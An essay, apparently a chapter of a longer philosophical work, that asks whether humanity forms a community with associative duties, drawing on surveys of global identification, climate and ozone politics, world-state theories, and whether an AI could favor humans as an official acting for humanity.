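*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) introduced a nine-question scale for comparing how much people identify with different groups. Americans answered each question once about people in their community, once about Americans and once about all humans everywhere. *The Psychologist*, a British magazine, reports that the researchers thought the scale had "substantial merit" and wanted to find out why some people identify with humanity more deeply than others.

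High scores on this scale sometimes go with great altruism. In *Identification with All of Humanity (IWAH) Predicts Extraordinary Altruism*, Marsh (2023) compared 27 altruistic kidney donors with 56 similar people who had not donated. People were 80 percent more likely to be donors for each additional point of identification with humanity. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* summarizes studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. These studies suggest that a sense of belonging to one human family was what the rescuers most had in common. However, donors and rescuers are very unusual people, and the rescuers were describing their motives long afterward.

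Most people identify with humanity less than with smaller groups. In *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer asked about 200 adults in each of six countries how attached they felt to their local community, their nation and the world. In all six countries (the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran), attachment to the world was the weakest of the three. But people who identified more with their nation also tended to identify more with the world, so the three loyalties did not seem to compete.

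Hamer and her colleagues studied 9,807 people in 45 countries and found fairly small differences between countries. Identification with humanity was strongest in India, South Africa and Ghana. It was generally higher in countries with a lower quality of life, and in countries where people are especially loyal to their families and other close groups, which the researchers had not expected. It was also higher in less globalized countries, whereas Grimalda and colleagues had found it higher in more globalized ones. Hamer's study seems the better guide to differences between countries, since Grimalda's compared only six. If so, a sense of common humanity does not depend on foreign travel or imported films, and people need not loosen their local ties to have it.

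### What people give to foreigners

In *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), Nancy Buchan and her colleagues used the same six-country study to test whether identifying with the world affects what people do with money. Each participant divided ten tokens, worth about 50 cents each, among herself, a local fund and a world fund. The researchers doubled whatever went into the local fund and split it equally among the participant and three people from her area. They tripled the world fund and split it among those four and eight people from two foreign countries, which they did not name.

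| Use of one token | Returned to the giver | Returned to everyone together | Each person's total if everyone uses all ten this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Local fund | 0.50 | 2 | 20 |
| World fund | 0.25 | 3 | 30 |

A selfish participant would keep all her tokens. Someone who cared only about the people in her area would choose the local fund, because a token there returns two tokens to the four of them, while a token in the world fund returns them only one. The world fund is the best choice only for someone who also cares about the foreigners.

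People who identified more with the world gave more to the world fund, and their expectations of what others would give did not fully explain this. Other things being equal, people with the highest possible score for identifying with the world gave about 1.8 tokens more than people with the lowest. National identity made no significant difference to how much people gave to the fund.

The people who identified most with the world also tended to overestimate how much others would give to the world fund. Miller describes fellow nationals as feeling committed to one another and believing that the feeling is returned. The people with the most faith in humanity's commitment were somewhat mistaken about it, which is awkward for the idea that humanity has this kind of mutual commitment.

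Favoring compatriots is nearly universal. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people make 12 decisions each. In each decision, the participant had ten units of money and could give any number to a partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner, or someone whose nationality the participant did not know. Participants gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39.

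The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it reflected a wish to favor compatriots more than a wish to disadvantage foreigners. People varied much more within countries than between them. Most of the money was hypothetical, but some participants in Brazil, India and Poland received real payments and behaved in much the same way.

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, report a Gallup survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries. Respondents, who had nothing to gain themselves, divided a hypothetical 1,000 dollars between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world, assuming both had the same standard of living. They gave the stranger from anywhere about 375 dollars on average. Interviewers asked half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, which made hardly any difference across all the survey's decisions.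 So people who favor compatriots seem mostly to think that they should. About 26 percent of respondents split the money equally in every decision, even when one recipient was a relative or friend.

These answers can be converted into a weight like the one in the vaccine case by assuming, as economists often do, that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who has twice as many. A person who gives 625 dollars to a compatriot and 375 to a foreigner then counts the compatriot's interests about 1.7 times as much. A government needed a weight above three to keep the vaccine. Giving away imaginary money is very different from allocating medicine, but the average respondent does not seem to give compatriots nearly that much priority.

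People in a country can identify strongly with humanity and still share unequally with distant people. India had one of the highest levels of identification with humanity in the study by Hamer and colleagues, but in the Gallup survey Indians gave the more distant of two people about 26 percent of the money, one of the lowest shares of any country surveyed.

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, linked attitudes to behavior in about 11,000 people in the United States, China and four other Asian societies. They sorted participants by a measure that combines identification with humanity and openness to other cultures. In one experiment, people in the highest group gave compatriots 59 percent of their money and foreigners 56 percent, while people in the lowest group gave 51 and 45 percent. Those who identify with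 humanity are therefore more generous to both compatriots and foreigners and favor compatriots less, but they still favor them slightly.

None of these experiments included anyone who was not human. A participant who gives half her money to a foreigner may feel that they belong together as human beings, or she may want to help whoever would benefit. The second explanation would not make humanity an ethical community. Liu and his colleagues mention that people who identify with all humanity also tend to have more pro-environmental attitudes. This fits a general concern for others at least as well as a special loyalty to humans, but it is weak evidence because protecting the environment also helps people.

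### Members without a memory

In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer wrote that humanity "has members but no memory", and concluded that it has no history or culture of its own. People have written histories of the whole species, but someone can know about a past without regarding it as their own. A Pole born in 1990 may say that "we" rose against the Germans in 1944, and feel pride and grief about it. She can know just as much about the Taiping Rebellion without feeling either.

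Avishai Margalit, who wrote about self-determination with Joseph Raz, explains why memory might matter so much. In *The Ethics of Memory*, he asks whether people have any obligation to remember. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, he connects memory with the caring found in thick relations, such as those between family members or comrades in arms. In one of his examples, a colonel's forgetfulness about a soldier offended the public, because people expect comrades to care about each other. The thin relation between any two human beings does not involve this kind of caring, so it mostly does not require them to remember one another.

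Margalit makes an exception for gross crimes against humanity, such as the gas chambers and the gulag, which he thinks everyone should remember because remembering helps to prevent new ones. But this reason is about preventing future crimes. A historian can help to prevent a genocide by studying an earlier one without feeling that she and its victims belonged to the same community.

Some events look like common memories. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first moon landing in 1969, and many still say that "we" went to the moon. The astronauts left a plaque saying that they had come in peace for all mankind, though they also planted an American flag. The Second World War affected most of the world, but people remember it as a victory, a defeat, an occupation or a famine, depending on where they live. Mill thought that collective pride and humiliation over the same events did most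 to create a nationality, but events that make one nation proud often humiliate another.

COVID-19 may be a better example. Nearly everyone alive in 2020 faced the same danger within a few months, and no group of people was the enemy. Yet many people in poorer countries also remember waiting for vaccines that richer countries had already bought. The eradication of smallpox has less of this problem. Health workers from countries on both sides of the Cold War ended a disease that had killed people for centuries. Everyone born since has benefited, but few people think about it.

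In *The slow creation of humanity*, McFarland (2011) thinks people have slowly created the idea of a single human family since the fifteenth century. He tells this history through five people, including Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish friar who defended the native peoples of the Americas, Granville Sharp, an English opponent of slavery, and Eleanor Roosevelt, who led the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Humanity could be proud of this past, which has heroes from more than one country. But most schoolchildren learn about their own nation's heroes first, and many never hear of Sharp.

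Nations once had the same problem. The sociologist Daniel Levy, in the Carnegie Council's *Globalization and the Emergence of Cosmopolitan Memories*, points out that nineteenth-century critics thought nation-states too large to have common memories, unlike smaller communities, whose solidarity seemed natural. Many French peasants of the time could not speak French and thought of the next valley as foreign, but their grandchildren thought of themselves as French and mourned soldiers from provinces they had never visited.

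The comparison shows that a community of strangers can acquire a shared memory, but not that humanity will. The French had a state that ran the schools, conscripted young men and built railways, and a German neighbor that had defeated them in 1871.

Past attempts to treat humanity as one community are not encouraging either. McKeil (2025), in *Cosmopolitan Imaginaries and International Disorder*, describes several since the eighteenth century, including world communism and the liberal globalization that followed the Cold War. He argues that when people claim to speak for all of humanity, groups that do not see themselves in the description demand recognition, and nationalists gain support. After the First World War, for example, Japan asked for a principle of racial equality in the Covenant of the League of Nations, and the other powers left it out, which gave Japanese diplomats good reason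 to doubt that the League's idea of humanity included them.

In McKeil's view, these conflicts help to create exclusive forms of national feeling, so national feeling is not simply a long-standing obstacle to cosmopolitanism. This leaves open whether a movement that took the excluded groups seriously from the beginning would do better.

A shared identity may also depend less on a common past than Walzer thinks. Margalit recalls his parents debating what Jews should do after the Holocaust. One of them thought it would be a terrible mistake to build a community around remembering the dead, and wanted one focused mainly on the future. Human beings certainly share a future, including a climate that no country can control alone. But Renan thought a nation needed both common memories and a wish to go on living together. People who share only a future problem may feel free to part once they have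 solved it.

### Human rights as a public culture

Walzer's title refers to thick and thin morality. A thick morality belongs to a particular society and its history, and includes detailed beliefs about work, family, education and who should get what. Thin morality is the minimum he thinks applies everywhere, including opposition to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor.

Walzer illustrates thin morality with a 1989 march in Prague that he saw on television. Demonstrators against the communist government carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the signs meant, and thought that people almost anywhere could have joined the march. The demonstrators wanted an end to lies and arbitrary arrests. A viewer in Chicago could fully support these demands without knowing how Czechs ought to pay for their hospitals.

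Human rights might serve as a thin public culture for the whole world. Governments argued over the Universal Declaration before the United Nations adopted it in 1948, and since then people in very different countries have appealed to it against their rulers, much as patients in Arden could appeal to their nation's understanding of medical care. Human rights also include some account of what people owe one another, which Miller wants a public culture to provide.

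Any public culture that humanity shares specifies much less than a national culture does. The people of Arden have agreed to provide dialysis and the people of Corra have agreed to provide good schools, but humanity has no settled view on either. If a public culture determines what its members owe one another, then people may owe each other, as members of humanity, little more than protection from slavery and massacre and some help after an earthquake.

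For Walzer, thin morality is made up of "reiterated features" of separate thick moralities, a phrase quoted in Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, so it does not come from a common life. If two villages on opposite sides of a mountain range each decided, without any contact, that neighbors should help rebuild a burned house, having the same rule would not give anyone in one village a duty to rebuild houses in the other.

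The reviewer doubts that different cultures agree even on this much, since many have permitted slavery and vile treatment of conquered enemies. He would base universal morality on something inviolable in every human being. This may well be a better defense of human rights, but it doesn't need the idea of a human community. If what a person is makes it wrong to enslave her, it is wrong whether or not she and her captor have anything in common. Miller treats human rights in much the same way.

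Miller also doubts that anyone can be a citizen of the world in more than a figurative sense. In his view, citizens accept burdens and restrain their demands because they trust their fellow citizens to do the same. A woman in Oslo may give up flying to protect the climate and call herself a world citizen. Miller would admire her concern for others but would not call it citizenship, because she has no arrangement with people in Texas or Shanghai and cannot expect them to give up anything in return.

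She might reply that citizens' trust had to begin somewhere. The Gallup survey gives this reply some support. Cappelen and his colleagues found that people who had lived longer under democracy were more willing to share with distant people, both when they compared age groups within countries and when they compared migrants living in the same country. Their results suggest that political institutions can widen people's loyalties, though the evidence from age groups depends partly on how the researchers corrected answers they thought respondents had given backward.

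### Whether belonging to humanity is valuable in itself

Being human is not enough to satisfy Miller's condition of intrinsic value, because the condition concerns a relationship, and two people can both be human without having had anything to do with each other. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought humans could favor one another without any such relationship, but that is a different argument.

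A thought experiment by Samuel Scheffler provides some evidence that people value belonging to humanity. Suppose a woman knows that she will live a normal life, but that everyone else will die in a disaster 30 days after her death. Scheffler expects she would be horrified, and not only for the victims. Much of what she does might seem pointless to her. If she were working on a cancer treatment that needed another 50 years of research, she would have little reason to carry on. He thinks the reaction would be similar if nobody died early but people stopped having children.

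If he is right, people's lives go better because they have a place in a human history that will continue after them. This resembles the value liberal nationalists find in taking part in something earlier generations built. It is less clear that the successors have to be human. A cancer researcher needs human patients, but a mathematician might be content even if her future readers were not human. The example also provides little evidence about relationships between people who are alive at the same time. The woman in Oslo could depend on future generations to give her work meaning without having any valuable relationship with a farmer in Bolivia today.

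Hurka's view looks more promising here, because it concerns what people have done together. Two health workers who vaccinated people against smallpox, one in Ethiopia and one in India, took part in the same great good even if they never met. But most people benefited from the campaign without taking part in it. Much of human history also consists of people harming one another. The descendants of slaves and of slave traders, for example, share a past, but not one of doing good together.

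Even on a generous view, the resulting bonds would be weak. In the earlier illustration, a family scored 9 for closeness and 9 for shared good, and Canada scored 1 and 9. Suppose humanity also scores 9 for shared good, but only 0.1 for closeness. Multiplying the scores gives humanity 0.9, a tenth of Canada's score and a ninetieth of the family's. If a parent may count her child's life as ten strangers' lives, then on the same scale a person could count a fellow human's life as 1.1 outsiders' lives. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a group could pass Miller's test and still justify little more than using membership to break ties.

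### Whether a "we" needs a "they"

Anderson observed that the members of every nation imagine other nations beyond its borders. Some philosophers go further and hold that any collective identity requires an outsider. If they are right, humanity could not be a community however much its members had in common, because no human beings would be outside it. In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, Abizadeh (2005) rejects two arguments for this view.

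The recognition argument, which comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, is that a person can see herself as a self only if someone else recognizes her as one and she recognizes that person in return. A ruler surrounded by people he regards as tools gets no recognition from them, because he does not think their opinion counts. By analogy, Danes could see themselves as a nation only if another nation recognized them as one.

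The dialogue argument, which Abizadeh takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is that people work out who they are by talking with others. A girl raised without language or company would not develop an ordinary sense of herself. If groups are like people in this respect, a group also needs someone outside it to talk to in order to work out its identity.

Abizadeh replies that both arguments rest on the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Everyone at a dance needs a partner, but the dance does not need another dance. A person needs other people for recognition and conversation, but a group already contains people who can recognize one another as members and argue about what their membership means, as Danes do among themselves.

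A group may need a contrast to define itself, since "Danish" would mean nothing if it applied to everything, but the contrast need not be with another group. Abizadeh finds a version of the opposing view in the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, and thinks she confuses difference with otherness. To understand what honesty is, people must be able to distinguish it from dishonesty, but they don't need a separate population of liars. Human beings could likewise define their community by contrast with how they used to treat one another, or with a future they want to avoid.

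The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that politics requires an opposing group. Abizadeh answers that Schmitt conflates two kinds of sovereignty. External sovereignty is independence from other states, so it makes sense only if other states exist. Internal sovereignty is final authority over the people within a territory, which a state could have even if it were the only one on earth. Nationalists tie national identity to both kinds of sovereignty, which makes it seem that every people must have foreigners.

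An extreme case supports Abizadeh. Suppose a disease killed everyone outside Denmark. The Danes would no longer have a public culture distinct from anyone else's, so on a strict reading they would fail one of Miller's conditions. But it would be strange to say that they therefore no longer owed one another pensions. However, the Danes would still remember being one nation among others, and humanity has no such memory.

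Abizadeh claims only that a global identity is possible, and accepts that it may face many obstacles. In *Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate*, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer reviews evidence that people can be attached to their own group without being hostile to others, and that much discrimination comes from favoring insiders. This supports the hope that loyalty to humanity would not require an enemy. But Brewer has also argued that people want their groups to make them distinct as well as to include them. This could be a psychological obstacle to a global identity, because a group that includes everyone does not distinguish its members from other people. Yet Brewer was also one of the researchers who found that identification with the world predicted gifts to the world fund, so such an identity can evidently have some effect despite its lack of distinctness.

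Philosophers have a related disagreement about whether solidarity requires something to oppose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sally Scholz thinks that political solidarity always opposes something, such as injustice or tyranny, while Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that a common adversity is enough. On his view, villagers who rebuild together after a fire act in solidarity even if nobody set it, and people could have solidarity as human beings in fighting a virus. But he also requires them to commit themselves to a common goal, trust one another to do their part and share one another's fate. The countries that bought up vaccine did little of this.

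If a human identity did need an outsider, animals would be the obvious candidate. They provide a contrast, since people have long defined humanity by what other animals supposedly lack, such as reason or speech. But animals could not satisfy the recognition argument. A dog can recognize its owner, and perhaps that she is upset, but it cannot acknowledge humanity as a community with a standing of its own. People have also always lived among animals, and most still identify more with their nation than with their species, so a contrast alone does not seem to be enough.

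An alien invasion might give humanity a shared identity. In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Machines that competed with people or threatened them might have a similar effect, although some people would probably side with the machines. An identity formed this way would depend on fear and might not outlast the danger.

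Unlike animals, conscious machines, if any come to exist, might understand what humanity is, recognize it as a community, and argue with its members about what it stands for. On Hegel's view, though, recognition counts only if it comes from someone one recognizes in return, so people could not get it from machines they regarded as tools. People could recognize machines as selves and still favor one another, as Danes recognize Swedes and favor Danes. But by then the machines might have worked beside people for generations, spoken their languages and helped cure their diseases, and it would be hard to explain why they were not part of the same history.

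## Whether humanity governs itself and answers for what it does

Miller describes a nation as making choices that its members can see as their own, and they generally have to live with the results. Humanity has warmed the climate, but nobody chose that on its behalf. We need to know whether humanity acts at all before asking whether it governs itself.

### Whether humanity can act

List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, define an agent as something that has preferences and acts to satisfy them in light of its beliefs. A dog, unlike a rock, is an agent. A group can also be an agent if it has rules for making decisions and carrying them out, as companies and well-run states do. The passengers in a subway carriage have no such rules, so they are not a group agent.

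Humanity as a whole does little to govern itself. The United Nations has rules, but its members are states, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen's complaint that the veto places those five above the organization's law. When Russia or the United States blocks a decision, a Bolivian has little reason to think of the outcome as partly hers.

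List and Koenig-Archibugi ask the less demanding question of whether a population could act as one if it had democratic institutions. They think its members' preferences would have to combine into a consistent whole, and its members would have to be united enough to carry out their decisions. Their example is an imaginary world vote on greenhouse gases, with three groups of about equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
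|---|---|---|---|
| Many Europeans | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut | Nobody cuts |
| Some of the world's poor | Only rich countries cut | Nobody cuts | All countries cut |
| Climate skeptics | Nobody cuts | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut |

The question of what humanity wants has no answer in this case, because whichever policy wins, two thirds of the world would prefer one of the others. If all countries cut, for example, the poor and the skeptics would both rather that nobody did.

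Such circles seem to be rare in real votes, though nobody appears to have looked for them across borders. They can also disappear even while the groups still disagree about which policy is best. Suppose the skeptics decide that if there must be cuts, as few countries as possible should make them, and so move "only rich countries cut" up to second place. All three groups now see the options on a single scale, from most countries cutting to fewest, and "only rich countries cut" beats each alternative by two to one. List and Koenig-Archibugi call this shared understanding of a dispute "meta-agreement", and suspect that a self-governing people needs it more than it needs consensus.

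The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was roughly this compromise, since it set binding targets only for rich countries. But even a consistent majority preference achieves little if those in the minority can opt out. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew.

The International Criminal Court is a more hopeful example. In the mid-1990s some governments wanted a strong, independent court to try people for genocide and war crimes. Others wanted a weak court or none, and a third group wanted one that the Security Council controlled. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer from the governments' arguments that their rankings formed the same kind of circle. Yet in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, with 7 against and 21 abstaining. The court's supporters had argued their case at a series of conferences, making little use of threats or rewards,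 while human rights groups gave small delegations free legal advice and translations. Most of the undecided governments came to support a strong court.

This is good evidence that argument can change what governments want, but weaker evidence about humanity, because governments do not always want what their people want. The United States, China, Russia and India, which together have about two fifths of the world's population, also have not joined the court.

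### Ozone and climate

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty originally covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

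This looks a lot like humanity acting. Governments agreed about the science, pursued a common goal and tightened the limits as the evidence got worse. The treaty also provides for some majority rule. Two thirds of the members, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries, can speed up the phaseout of a listed chemical, and their decision binds those who voted against it.

But a bargain between self-interested states explains most of the success. The American government estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country joined. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their costs, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

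Climate change is a better test than ozone depletion of whether there is a common will, because countries have much less self-interested reason to act on it. Suppose that ten equal countries can each spend 10 billion dollars on protecting the atmosphere. In the ozone case, each country's spending brings 12 billion dollars of benefits to that country and further benefits to the others, so even a selfish government spends the money. In the climate case, each country's spending brings 3 billion dollars of benefits to every country, including itself. If all ten spend, each pays 10 billion and gets 30 billion, but a government that stops spending saves 10 billion and loses only 3 billion. A single agent in charge of all ten countries would spend the money in both cases, while ten separate governments would be likely to fail to do so in the climate case.

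The record on climate change is consistent with this. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent above their 1990 level. Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for their climate conferences, so they decide by consensus. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target, and the United States has left it twice.

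Decisions about AI have so far been more like the climate talks. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss how to govern it. Neither can stop a company from training a model. Governments may not even have reached meta-agreement, since some treat AI mainly as a danger to everyone, some as a race they must win, and some as a source of wealth from which richer countries might exclude them.

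### Trust first or institutions first

Miller thinks humanity lacks the trust that leads citizens to accept burdens and restrain their demands. In *The idea of global citizenship*, Miller argues that such restraint requires citizens to know who their fellow citizens are, expect the same restraint from them, and know enough about their beliefs and interests to tell what they would find intolerable. A Dane has a fair idea of what would outrage other Danes, but probably not of what would outrage a village in Laos.

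The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought citizenship requires foreigners, writing that a citizen is by definition "a citizen among citizens in a country among countries". Miller disagrees, replying that Roman citizens would happily have extended their empire over other cities without worrying about the citizenships this abolished. So he does not rule out world citizenship by definition. He also admits that most voters in today's democracies support whichever party suits them and leave it to party leaders to protect minorities from the worst treatment. This makes a nation less different from the world, since diplomats can practice such restraint too. But party leaders answer to a public that broadly agrees about equal rights.

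The sociologist Craig Calhoun also thinks democracy depends on strong ties within a particular people. *Cosmopolitan Liberalism and its Limits* argues that republics need solidarity among their citizens in a way that empires do not. Calhoun describes cosmopolitanism as the "class consciousness of frequent travelers", because it comes most easily to people with good passports and expense accounts. Elites run most of the charities and campaigns that are supposed to speak for the world's people, and few of these organizations are internally democratic. He does not think democracy has a natural maximum size, and he thinks the European Union could become more democratic. But he thinks this would require Europeans to be more closely tied to one another than to outsiders, so even a fully democratic Europe would not show that a people can exist without outsiders.

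The political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi are the best-known defenders of cosmopolitan democracy, which would extend democratic control beyond the state without creating a world state. According to the Evatt Foundation's *It never has been easy*, Held thinks global ties are straining a form of democracy built for separate nations. The Danish parliament, for example, can decide what Danes emit but not how far the sea rises in Denmark. Held and Anthony McGrew described countries whose fortunes depend on one another as "overlapping communities of fate". The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka objects that people belong to the same community of fate only if they care about one another's fate and want to share it. Two companies competing for a contract, for example, affect each other greatly without forming a community.

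Cosmopolitan democrats can accept this and say that the caring comes later. List and Koenig-Archibugi describe an optimistic view in which global institutions encourage a global people to form, and that people then strengthens the institutions. Pessimists say that weak institutions and the lack of a global people perpetuate each other. The optimists get some support from the finding that people who have lived longer under democracy share more with distant strangers. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, also gives them some support. Its members began in 1987 with modest cuts and agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely three years later, once they had some experience of working together. But that trust was between governments, and most people have never heard of the treaty and do not feel any closer to foreigners because of it.

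McKeil adds that any institution for the whole world places some authorities above others, and the states and groups ranked lower tend to contest its right to rule. He thinks this helps explain why growing trade and contact have not produced a stable world order. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, examines four versions of the claim that world democracy is a mistake without a global people, and finds none of them decisive. That seems right about whether world democracy is possible, but it does not show that humanity governs itself now.

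### Whether a world state is coming

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that humanity will end up with a world state whether or not anybody plans one, and guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years. By a world state he means only a single legitimate authority over organized violence. Countries could keep their own economies, cultures and even armies, but none could decide on its own to go to war.

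Wendt argues that people and groups want others to recognize them as equals, and that they fight when others refuse. Countries also compete to develop better weapons, which makes the fighting harder to bear. He thinks every arrangement short of a world state is unstable for one of these reasons. A world empire would face revolts from the subjects it did not recognize as equals. A league of peaceful countries would last longer, but each member would keep the right to start killing outsiders again, so nobody's standing as an equal would be secure.

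Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. On average, the number has halved roughly every 260 years, and at that rate it would take about another 2,000 years to reach one. But the number has risen since 1945, as empires broke up. Wendt takes this as support for his theory, because peoples have to win recognition before they can freely join anything larger. He may be right, but if a fall and a rise in the number of states both support the theory, we can't test it by counting states. He concedes that countries with nuclear weapons may prefer deterring one another to giving up their sovereignty.

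Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little apart from death is beyond the power of human free will, and sees no reason to think a world state is inevitable. It seems safer to treat Wendt's argument as a reason to think a world state is possible, and perhaps even likely in the very long run.

Koenig-Archibugi asks instead whether a democratic world state could be achieved and could last. He built a statistical model of how long democracies have survived in most of the world's countries over 120 years, given their geography, economy, culture and society. Then he used it to predict how long democracy would survive in an imaginary country with the characteristics of the whole world. He concludes that a democratic world state is realistic enough to consider seriously. This is a better method than repeating Kant's warning that a world state would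 become a "soulless despotism". But the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, since every country in the data had neighbors and none had eight billion people.

### Who answers for emissions and for AI

Miller used a rioting mob and an employee-controlled factory as his two models of collective responsibility. Humanity does not resemble the mob, because people who burn fuel to keep warm or get to work are not pursuing a shared aim. It is not much like the factory either, where even the dissenting employees shared in the gains and had a vote. The average person in Chad causes about a hundredth as much carbon dioxide as the average American, gets few of the benefits, and has no vote in the countries that emit the most. If humanity as a whole were liable for climate damage and divided the bill equally, a Chadian farmer would owe as much as a Texas oil executive, even though the farmer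 is more like a villager living downstream of the factory than one of its employees.

The liable groups must therefore be smaller than humanity. They include companies and states, and perhaps citizens who had a fair chance to change what their state did.

A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. A nurse in Lagos who uses a chatbot to look up drug doses benefits a little from their work, but she cannot vote for the companies' directors or for the governments that could regulate them. If one of these systems caused a disaster, she would be among the people owed compensation.

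She may also have a claim to a say beforehand. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, starts from the democratic principle that those who hold power should answer to the people it affects. He asks why Iraqis should have had no recourse when the United States decided to invade their country. By the same principle, the nurse should have some influence over decisions about AI that could change her life. Being affected gives her a claim to a vote, but she could be answerable for the result only if she actually had one. A world democracy would therefore give people like her both power and a share of the responsibility for the results.

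People can still have a duty to fix a problem they did not cause. If a man collapses in a subway carriage and it takes four people to carry him out, the passengers cannot excuse themselves by saying that they are not a group. They have to form one for long enough to help him. Humanity might have a similar duty to organize itself against pandemics or dangerous machines. But the passengers have their duty because the man needs help and they can give it, not because they are members of a group. A guard on the platform would have the same duty.

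### Freedom from outside rule

Humanity has done badly on Miller's conditions so far, but a people can fail them all and still have a strong claim that nobody else should rule it.

In 1946 India's two largest political parties could not agree on a constitution, or even on whether India should remain one country. Their disagreement ended in partition and hundreds of thousands of deaths, but few people today think the disagreement gave Britain a right to stay. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Indians had a valid complaint against the viceroy simply because they were capable of running their affairs in some way, together or apart, and he did not answer to them. The complaint did not depend on their having a common religion, a common language or much trust in one another.

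Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit explain this complaint in terms of domination. Koenig-Archibugi describes the freedom they value as secure protection from arbitrary interference. A kind governor who builds clinics and leaves people alone still dominates them if he could close the clinics and they could not stop him. Machines that ran the power grid, the courts and the food supply well would dominate people in the same way if nobody could overrule them or switch them off. Danes and Bolivians could both object to this without sharing a public culture or owing each other anything special.

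It would also be hard to give up this claim on everyone's behalf. Colonial powers often relied on treaties in which a single ruler had signed away a whole people's land, and such treaties look worthless now because the ruler had no authority to do that. If one country's voters decided to let machines govern them, their decision would not bind other countries. Only a body that could decide for all of humanity might hand over control of the whole world, and no such body exists. Humanity's disunity weakens its claim to be a self-governing people, but it also protects its members from having that claim given up for them.

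The complaint may be against other human beings. If an American company controlled the machines, the nurse in Lagos would be in much the same position as Indians under the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858. She could object to the American company's power for the same reason she could object to rule by the machines themselves.

Humanity may need more unity to enforce its claim to self-rule than to have one. Colonies could become independent one at a time, as India did in 1947 and Ghana in 1957, but a single country might not be able to free itself from machines that operated everywhere. The philosopher James Bohman, who does not want a world state, concedes that protecting people from domination would require some global institutions, according to a Carnegie Council review of his work. The anticolonial leaders at the 1945 Pan-African Congress saw no conflict between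 self-rule and world unity. They included Kwame Nkrumah, who later led Ghana to independence, and they demanded self-rule for Black Africa in the same sentence that accepted "inevitable world unity and federation". They objected to rule by others but were ready to accept a common authority in which Africans had a part.

Independence gave Ghanaians control of their own government, but it did not entitle them to have anyone else give their interests more weight than a Briton's. People could likewise have a claim not to be ruled by machines even if the interests of conscious machines mattered as much as their own, because that claim is about who decides.

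## Whether these grounds could support an AI that favors humanity

Associative duties bind only a group's members. A Swedish pharmacist who works in a Copenhagen hospital does not owe Danes what Miller thinks they owe one another, even if she is fond of them, because she does not belong to their nation. If humanity met all of Miller's conditions, human beings would owe one another something extra, but an AI would have no such duty of its own because it is not a human being.

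An AI could stand to humanity as an official, a member or a tool. The pharmacist may still put Danish patients first when vaccine is scarce, as an official, because the Danish health service employs her to carry out its duties. She may also settle in Denmark and become a member of the nation. The refrigerator where she keeps the doses is a tool, which is used to serve Danes but has no obligations to anyone.

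### An official, a member or a tool

Officials carry out duties that belong to the people they represent. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital being whose pleasures are thousands of times more intense than any human's. He thinks this would betray the office, which exists to protect one particular community. It would be just as much a betrayal if the mayor had grown up in Toronto, because the duty comes with the office. If an AI held a similar office for humanity, it could favor humans without being human.

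An official may not favor the people she serves more than they may favor one another. If Danes may count a Danish life as two foreign lives, the pharmacist may not count it as five just because she is on duty. In the earlier illustration, a person could count a fellow human's life as only 1.1 outsiders' lives, and an AI acting for humanity could give it no more weight than that.

An official also needs instructions from somebody entitled to give them. The pharmacist gets hers from a ministry that answers to Danish voters. Humanity has no such body, and no settled view on most of what its members owe one another. The companies that build AI could write the instructions, but humanity did not appoint them to do so.

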